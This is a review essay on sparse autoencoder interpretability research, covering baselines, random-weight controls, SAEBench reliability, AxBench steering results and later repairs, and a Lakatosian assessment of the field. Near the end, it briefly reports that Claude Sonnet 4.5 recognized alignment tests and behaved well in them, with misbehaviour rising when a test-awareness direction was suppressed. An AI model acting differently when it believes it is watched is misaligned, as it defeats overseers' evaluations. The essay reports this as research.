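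A stronger baseline reduced the SAE's advantage in that experiment without eliminating it. Kantamneni and Engels also found it considerably easier to spot dataset problems with SAEs, because public tools already describe the latents. They suspected that their substitute for the SAE would fail where a misleading pattern was only the second or third most important one the probe used. So the study gives a strong reason not to expect better classifiers from these SAEs, but a weaker reason to dismiss them as tools for inspecting data.

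### Random baselines

Researchers can also test a method where there is little or nothing for it to find. If it still scores high, a high score is not good evidence that the method has found something.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before any training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable representation.

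A language model tested each latent's description by using it to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. Scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially at the larger sizes, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider at small sizes, and an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models had also found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

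Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may explain the similarity. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve this sparse structure. An SAE can then find a latent for a single word, which is easy to describe. To check for this, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents there were more abstract. In random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The standard score largely did not capture this difference.

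The paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like a criticism of SAEs. The later title refers to the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data, where they could compare an SAE's latents with the true features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 features. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, three designs explained roughly 70 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK,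 recovered 99.9 percent, so the task was solvable.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones. The SAEs unsurprisingly missed the rarest features, which appeared about three times in a million samples. Still, a researcher looking only at reconstruction could not have known that TopK recovered far more features than the others.

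The team then trained SAEs on real language models with some parts fixed at random values. One version had random decoder directions, and another had random encoder directions. A third, which the team called "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions move only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

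| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, with baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing score comes from the random decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen SAE, and neither baseline is close to the trained SAE on both tasks. Taking the best baseline for each measure favours the baselines, just as taking the best SAE on test data favoured SAEs in the probing study.

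The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can have the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r, and training can choose it. If a true feature lies along u, the learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these SAEs have practically no chance of aligning closely with any given feature, which is correct, but they can align with it partially. Their encoders are also free to learn.

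The statistical tests support the same conclusion. Across the models and layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs each, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, all the editing scores were between about 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would get 0.5. A tie near 0.5 suggests that none of the SAEs could edit much there.

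When a trained SAE does tie with a random one, Bayes' rule gives the consequence:

new odds = old odds × P(score if the SAE found real features) / P(score if it did not)

If random SAEs score as well as trained ones, the two probabilities are about equal and the odds stay the same. Any confidence in SAEs that came from high interpretability scores is then unwarranted. But the tie is no reason to be more pessimistic than before the scores came out. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the approach.

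### How reliable the benchmarks are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. As one check, he made two damaged versions of a trained SAE. He shuffled the decoder's directions in one so that they no longer matched the latents, and made the other entirely random, keeping only the usual number of active latents.

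| SAE | Probing with five latents | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability, because those tests use only the encoder. The SAEs with random decoders in the earlier study had normally trained encoders, which helps explain why they did so well at probing. The fully random SAE scored well below the trained one on all six tests, so the claim that random SAEs do as well as trained ones is too strong. But its probing score was still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a score of 0.75 on this test would not be impressive.

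Chanin also ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have standard deviation s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by more than

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. The factor √2 appears because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs. For probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035. In Korznikov and colleagues' table, the gap between the trained SAE and the one with a random decoder is 0.029, so a single run of each could not have shown which was better.

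Two of the tests had worse problems than noise. Spurious Correlation Removal, which derives from Marks's work on removing gender from a classifier, measures how well a researcher can remove an unwanted cue by switching off latents. Chanin built a perfect SAE for artificial data, and this test ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

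He also trained four similar versions of an SAE, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the versions that clearly exceeded chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, including probing with one latent, a different version scored best in each of the three runs.

These findings weaken earlier verdicts both for and against new SAE designs. A design that won narrowly on one run may have done so by chance. Kantamneni and Engels had cited SAEBench to support the view that newer designs were not becoming more useful, because scores on most of its tasks did not consistently improve. If the tests cannot detect modest improvements, the lack of a trend is weak evidence that there were none.

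The negative result on 113 datasets holds up better. SAEBench has since added a test based on those datasets, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the six. With five latents, repeated runs of the test give almost the same score, so its threshold for a reliable difference was only 0.008. But even this test was poor at distinguishing versions of the same SAE design, and the audit did not examine whether it compares SAEs and ordinary probes fairly.

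### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both methods should have access to the same labels. Kantamneni and colleagues met this condition, since their SAE probes used the labels both to select latents and to train the final classifier. The condition matters most when people promote a method because it needs few labels or none. In Marks's gender example, a fair baseline must also work without gender labels, which rules out a probe trained on them but allows deleting gendered words.

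It is harder to judge whether the methods were tuned with equal effort. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of five kinds of baseline, but only one kind of classifier on SAE latents. They also ran every task on layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that a model might represent a concept with a few latents at some other layer. At layer 20, the baselines could still combine many weak clues, while a sparse SAE probe could not. The researcher who replied said a large effect would be surprising, but conceded that the choice of layer somewhat favoured the baselines. The commenter suggested including every method at several layers in the set of candidate methods.

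The team also made choices that favoured SAEs, such as using average test scores to decide which SAEs to include. More elaborate SAE probes might do better. Gallifant and colleagues found that they did on safety-related datasets, but against baselines that read only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried one of the same refinements, reducing each latent to on or off, without a significant gain. They concluded that researchers should put as much effort into improving the baseline as into improving the SAE probe.

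Compute is where SAEs usually get the easier terms. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end processor to train each SAE, whereas a linear probe is cheap. Comparisons that use publicly available SAEs leave this cost out. An SAE can serve many tasks, so it may be fair to spread the cost. If training it costs C, using it costs c per concept, and an ordinary probe costs p per concept including labels, the SAE becomes cheaper after

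n = C / (p − c)

concepts, provided p is larger than c. When an SAE probe needs the same labels as an ordinary probe, p and c are nearly equal and the SAE may never repay its cost. The calculation favours SAEs only when they save labelling or researchers' time. Kantamneni and Engels thought that a benchmark with a short time limit for inspecting data might show such a saving.

Finally, someone should already have given reasons to think the method would help on the task. The four hard conditions largely meet this standard, because the researchers had expected a few meaningful latents to be an advantage when a good ordinary probe is hard to learn. The case is weaker for individual datasets. A task such as judging logical entailment may depend on many concepts at once, or on something the model does not represent simply, and then even an excellent SAE could lose. Marks complained more generally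 that researchers had often chosen applications where interpretability had no realistic chance of adding anything.

### Whether a supervised probe is the right rival

The commenter who suspected that SAE probes were bound to lose to linear probes also had a broader objection. The commenter thought SAEs are interesting because they learn without labels and so might find the concepts a model actually uses. The DeepMind team had instead started from a concept defined by people and supplied clean examples of it. The commenter argued that a linear probe is in some sense the optimal tool for that job.

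Smith and colleagues, like Nanda in his reply to Marks, took the practical view that the loss counts against SAEs as a tool, whatever its cause. Someone who has to detect harmful requests has no reason to prefer a detector that learned its features without labels.

This reply is convincing for anyone who has the labels, but it doesn't tell people without labels whether to use an SAE. The researcher who answered comments on the 113-dataset study accepted that its results matter little to people who want SAEs only for unsupervised discovery. He still considered the results bad news, because he had hoped SAEs would be useful more broadly.

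SAEs also need a baseline when they are used for discovery, and a fair baseline must, like SAEs, work without being told what to find. One participant in the DeepMind discussion grouped SAEs with clustering and other unsupervised techniques, and doubted that anyone had shown SAEs to be better at generating hypotheses. Some of the alternatives need no access to a model's activations and no compute-intensive training beforehand. For example, Marks found in a model-auditing exercise that searching the training data by meaning was a strong baseline.

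Marks also thought that people often drew the wrong conclusion when a baseline won. If the winner is an obvious technique that involves no interpretability, the result suggests that interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task, and is only weak evidence about SAEs in particular. He put linear probes in this group when people use them only as classifiers. But when researchers examine what a probe responds to, as Kantamneni and colleagues did to find the full stops, the probe is arguably an interpretability method itself. Its success then makes SAEs look less useful, but not interpretability as a whole.

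## Whether the method failed or one implementation of it

Even a fair comparison tests particular SAEs used in a particular way. When they lose, supporters can always reply that a better version would have won. This is sometimes true, but supporters of any failing method can say it, so it needs checking. Steering is a good test case because SAEs did badly at it in a large January 2025 benchmark, and several groups have since tried to repair them.

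### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of detecting concepts in a model and steering the model towards them. It used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatic descriptions of the latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. Each concept therefore had its own latent, which the researchers used for steering.

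Most of the rival methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and steers along the result. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and to steer towards it. LoRA finetunes the model by training a small set of added weights. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request.

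Each steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. Five of them served to choose the steering strength and five to measure the result. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as zero if any of the ratings is zero. An answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction therefore gets nothing. The table gives averages over both models and all layers.

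| Method | Needs examples of the concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |

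The lowest possible nonzero score is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six of the SAE answers scored zero.

To address the possibility that the latents' descriptions were wrong, Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept. This brought detection close to the level of the supervised methods but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that is good for recognizing a concept can be poor for producing it. Wu and colleagues still attributed part of the SAEs' failure to the descriptions, which tend to name individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

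### Choosing latents by their effects

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to the model's input, others mainly affect its output, and few do both. A description based on the texts that activate a latent doesn't show which kind the latent is.

To find the useful ones, they first listed the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction most strongly promotes. They then amplified the latent while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked of those tokens. If r is that token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

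P = (1 − r/|V|) p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without it

Computing the output score takes one extra run of the model per latent and no labelled examples. One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a latent for hair in layer 22, which had an output score of 0.81, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

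Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on the larger model, with and without the latents that had low output scores.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues' result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
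| LoRA, Wu and colleagues' result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues' result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report. Even without the filter, their repeat scored well above AxBench's figures, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge was unstable. That unexplained difference makes up three quarters of the gain at layer 31. Relative to their own unfiltered scores, the filter produced an increase of 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

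The filtered average also covers only the latents that passed, while the rival methods' averages cover every concept. The SAE doesn't help a user who wants a concept whose latent failed the filter. This could affect many concepts, since even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of a random sample of latents from all layers.

In their study of 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues proposed another criterion that needs no labels. They measured how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token and kept the latents with the largest changes in either direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score over five SAE designs rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for the output score. On Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255.

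Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 percent over the output score. That figure is the difference between two gains, each calculated relative to SAEs without selection. Comparing the scores directly gives an improvement of about 30 percent. The new criterion also did worse than the output score in three of the 15 combinations of design and model. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several groups of high-ranking latents and kept the best group for each SAE.

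Such rankings are still rough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using more of the top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering with any of the selection methods, apparently because some of those latents had little effect or a harmful one.

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two latents whose similar appearance was misleading. They found them in cross-layer transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. Both latents responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second latent fed into later latents for the numerical colour codes used in programming, and suppressing it did change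 the answer when they asked for the code for green.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking latents and asked which one in each group would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each latent. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the later latents that each one feeds into. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it supports Arad and colleagues' view that one can tell little about a latent's effects from the texts that activate it.

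### A repair that needs labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to bring SAEs' scores close to those of the finetuned models. They took posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as baseball. For each pair of latent and tag, they checked how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs.

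Steering Gemma-2-9B with these pairs matched AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but remained below prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the new concepts. They took its score from AxBench, whose concepts were different and possibly harder. Prompting scored higher on the forum tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier concepts alone would not explain why SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. This is a good reason to think their latents were better, but it doesn't show how LoRA would have done on the new concepts.

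Jørgensen and Hansen's success seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents with labelled examples did not help steering. The results probably differ because AxBench required a latent for each of 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that some latent matched especially well. Their procedure finds topics that an SAE handles well, which may not include the topic a user needs.

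Using labels also weakens the case for an SAE, because somebody with labelled examples of a known concept could train ReFT-r1 or LoRA on them instead. For a user who wants to steer towards one known concept, supervised selection improves the score but gives up the method's main attraction, which is that it doesn't need labels.

The case is stronger when the labels already exist and one collection can describe many latents at once. Jørgensen and Hansen think their procedure is mainly useful for research. If a latent matches a tag, and amplifying the latent makes the model write about that topic, the tag is probably not just an accident of the dataset. They consider steering a form of controlled damage to a model, which makes it less useful in products.

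The criteria of Arad and of Wang and their colleagues don't rely on labels, but they limit the user to whichever concepts happen to have effective latents. The results after selection also undermine the expectation that a more interpretable SAE will be better for steering. Before selection, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 between an SAE's interpretability score and its steering score. After selection, it was 0.08, which they could not distinguish from zero.

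### Faults inside the SAE

Other researchers have looked for the fault in how people train SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE blends features when it has too few active latents per token. They also showed why the usual way of comparing SAEs hides this. In an artificial model with 11 features active on average, they built an SAE from the true features and allowed it five active latents. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, while an SAE trained under the same limit had an error of 2.73 even though its latents were wrong. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction would have rejected the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, training moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

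In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the best number of active latents seemed to be around 200, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain SAEs' poor steering results in AxBench. Amplifying a blended latent activates several concepts at once, possibly in combinations that never occurred in training, such as one word meaning dog, cat, bird and fish. They did not test this explanation with steering experiments.

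In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents. They measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents in GPT-2, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

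Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a larger k leaves many latents with nearly equal scores at the cutoff, so a slight change in wording can push a rare latent below its competitors. Paraphrases switched off 94 percent of the active latents closest to the cutoff, but only 0.6 percent of those farthest from it. As a repair, they added a training penalty for cases where a latent active on the original text fell behind its competitors on the paraphrase. On texts they had not used to design the repair, the rate for rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction barely changed. The repair did less for other models. The rate rose from 0.929 to 0.946 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell from 0.647 to 0.639 on Gemma-2-9B.

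Raising the number of active latents to stop them blending may therefore make the rare ones less stable. The two findings could still be compatible, because Huang and colleagues studied only TopK, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a design with a separate threshold for each latent works better when many are active. Neither study tested whether one design can avoid both problems.

### Limits that many SAEs share

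Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, questioned whether an SAE of any size would find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma-2-2B.

When researchers moved latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one, some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had missed information. To check whether the larger SAE's latents were indivisible, they trained a second SAE on its decoder directions. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model could pick the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. But the parts explained only about 55 percent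 of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition was far from complete.

Leask and colleagues trace the divisible latents to the sparsity penalty. In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. Let b and s be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square", so that a blue square produces the activation b + s. With the usual penalty on the sum of the latents' values, the costs are:

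- two latents, b and s, each at strength 1: 2λ
- one latent with direction (b + s)/√2, at strength √2: √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ

Six latents for the basic colours and shapes can reconstruct the activation perfectly, and so can nine latents for their combinations. Training favours the nine if the dictionary has room. Enlarging a dictionary can add concepts that a smaller one missed while merging others that the smaller one had kept separate.

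Reproducibility is another problem. If SAEs find features that really exist in a model, two SAEs trained similarly should find mostly the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small amounts of data and compared their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted two latents as the same if the latents were each other's counterparts and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The table shows the share of latents that met this standard on Gemma-2-2B.

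| SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, although most of the latents still differed by this standard.

The shares were still rising at 50 million tokens, so they don't establish a ceiling. Ghosh and colleagues also worked out conditions that would guarantee eventual agreement: the SAEs share a training objective, the data represent that objective accurately, training reaches the best solution, and all the best solutions contain the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, the last condition fails, and SAEs may keep disagreeing however much data they get. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting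 points learned substantially different features. They also cite a milder finding by Gerasimov and colleagues, that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that do reproduce.

### Four tests

This evidence suggests four questions to ask when somebody blames the implementation for a failure.

1. Does the failure recur across independent implementations?
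2. Does the diagnosis predict what a fix will change?
3. Does the repaired version keep the property that people wanted?
4. Is there an argument that no version can succeed?

AxBench's result recurred when Wang and colleagues tested SAEs they had trained themselves. Before they selected latents, steering scores were between 0.11 and 0.19 for all 15 combinations of SAE design and model, so a flaw in Gemma Scope or in a single architecture probably doesn't explain the result. But the concepts still came from automatic descriptions of latents, as they had in AxBench. A new implementation can test a diagnosis only if it changes the part under suspicion. That part of the procedure stayed the same here, so the recurrence doesn't count against the diagnosis that people were choosing the wrong latents.

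We ask about prediction to guard against repairs that raise a score for an unrelated reason. Arad and colleagues found that removing the same number of latents at random gave no significant improvement, so it mattered which ones they removed. But they measured success in that check by counting the same promoted tokens that define the output score, which made a positive result likely. AxBench is a harder test because its judge checks for the described concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found that leaving the output score out of their procedure made only a modest difference, so the score was not the main source of their gains.

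The sparsity diagnosis is less well supported. If SAEs steered poorly in AxBench mainly because too few latents were active, very sparse SAEs should steer especially badly. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with only about ten active latents per token, and these steered about as well as less sparse ones. Their selection procedure may have picked out the least blended latents, but the result still makes sparsity a weaker explanation for the AxBench results.

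Huang and colleagues' diagnosis correctly predicted which latents a paraphrase would switch off, but it did not lead directly to a fix. Widening the gap at the cutoff for every input halved the crowding, but it also lowered the stability of rare latents from 0.585 to 0.428 and quadrupled the reconstruction error. The fix that worked changed which latents stayed above the cutoff without changing the crowding.

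Whether a repair preserves what was useful about a method depends on what the user wanted from it. Huang and colleagues' repair needs paraphrases but no concept labels, so the SAE can still be used to look for concepts nobody has named. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the more stable latents are better for interpreting a model. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure keeps the latents readable and makes them more effective, but it can only find latents for topics somebody has already tagged.

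No one has given a convincing argument that SAE steering must fail, and AxBench contains evidence against such an argument. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single direction to the activations, and it scored more than three times as high as SAEs. Directions that steer well therefore exist, and an SAE could in principle contain them, though nothing in its training rewards finding them.

The blue square example applies to any large SAE with a sparsity penalty, so it gives a good reason not to expect ever larger dictionaries to produce canonical units, meaning a complete list of basic concepts. A different training objective might still produce one. The argument also matters much less for steering, since a latent for Einstein can be useful even if it divides into "scientist" and "German".

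AxBench supported the claims that SAE steering is worse than prompting and worse than steering with directions learned from examples. The repairs cast doubt on the claim about learned directions, although nobody has rerun all the methods on the same concepts. They don't cast doubt on the claim about prompting, because prompting still scored about twice as high as the best filtered SAE on Gemma-2-9B. A user who only wants a model to talk about baseball has no reason to care that developers train chat models to follow instructions, though Jørgensen and Hansen think this training can make the comparison seem unfair.

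### Progressive and degenerating programmes

In his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a series of repairs together. A research programme, in his sense, has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Because hypotheses are tested in groups, as Duhem pointed out, supporters can always find something in the belt to change, so Lakatos looked at what the changes achieve. He called a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its changes only explain away failures after they happen.

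Astronomy provides an example of each. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. When Mercury strayed too, they supposed that another planet, Vulcan, was responsible, but nobody ever found it.

The hard core of SAE research is roughly that a model's activations are combinations of a few meaningful directions. The belt includes the architecture, the number of active latents, the amount of data and the rule for choosing latents. By Lakatos's standard, the work on choosing latents is mildly progressive. Arad and colleagues' idea that latents have different roles predicted which ones would steer the model, and Wang and colleagues extended the idea of selecting by effect to another family of models. Jørgensen and Hansen also found, without having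 assumed it, that latents chosen only because their activity matched a tag steered the model towards that tag's topic.

But this last result fits badly with the explanation behind the first repair. Arad and colleagues had concluded that the inputs that activate a latent are a poor guide to whether it will steer well, yet Jørgensen and Hansen got good results by choosing latents by their activity on inputs. Perhaps automatic descriptions are poor while activity on a large tagged collection is informative, but nobody has tested this directly. If the repairs work for conflicting reasons, researchers have raised scores but don't yet have a better theory of why.

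Meanwhile, the larger claims about SAEs have narrowed. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues now recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Lakatos would count this change as degenerating, because the theory now predicts less. For someone who wants a tool, it is an honest narrowing that tells them what to expect. The same few years of research can therefore look like slow progress towards a tool or a retreat from the goal of listing a model's concepts.

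The best-known objection to Lakatos, pressed by Paul Feyerabend, is that he set no deadline for giving up on a degenerating programme. Such a programme may recover, and if it is reasonable to wait a little for that, it is hard to say why waiting longer would be unreasonable. Lakatos himself used the example of William Prout, a chemist who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him for the rest of the century. Then scientists discovered isotopes and found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. A chemist who gave up on Prout's idea in 1860 because of the evidence would have missed something true.

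Lakatos accepted much of this. He thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. He also thought journals could reasonably refuse to publish its papers and foundations could reasonably refuse to fund it.

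## What several results support together

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind called their own probing result "disheartening", but said it was not enough to make them change direction. Failures elsewhere also influenced them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had found no gain from SAE probes across 113 datasets, and SAEs had steered models badly in AxBench. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) had got poor results using SAEs for unlearning, in this case removing biosecurity-related knowledge from a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had just found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

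The team also counted the lack of successes as evidence. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find compelling tasks where they beat the baselines. The few wins with a clear comparison came mostly from niche or contrived settings. One involved regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use, a concept an SAE can probably capture easily.

The strength of an argument from a lack of successes depends on which tasks people have tested. The large comparisons all used tasks with known concepts, which are the easiest to score, so the argument is strongest for those tasks.

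Smith and colleagues acknowledged that any one result was weak evidence. A success might be cherry-picked, a failure might come from a task that suited SAEs badly, and even several successes might not justify the training and research required. They also found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Their main conclusion was therefore that they no longer expected SAEs to transform the rest of interpretability, a possibility they thought was the strongest reason for the field's large investment.

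*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a later failure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized alignment tests as tests and behaved well in them. When they subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind team wrote that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

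### Successes and their simpler rivals

The announcement also listed some "signs of life", including uses in auditing models and generating hypotheses about text. The team also reported its own success in finding faults in datasets. For each use, it matters whether a simpler tool would have done as well.

The DeepMind team found the fault in its data while comparing harmful and harmless prompts. One of the SAE latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team then removed such differences, which helped the linear probe too, so the published scores don't reflect the SAEs' role in finding the fault.

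The study of 113 datasets showed that an ordinary probe can reveal similar faults, and Smith and colleagues thought a probe would probably have worked for them too, given more time. But they doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. In both studies the researchers found the faults with an SAE first, and finding a fault with a probe is easier once somebody knows there is something to find. The evidence supports SAEs as a convenient way to inspect data, but not as the only way.

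A researcher can inspect data with an SAE from any model that can process the text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built tools on this idea in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of an SAE's 65,536 latents each text activated. To compare two collections, they looked for the latents whose frequency differed most. Comparing Grok-4 with nine other models this way, they found that it was more likely to clarify ambiguous questions. When a language model compared the texts directly, the search cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it found were smaller on average.

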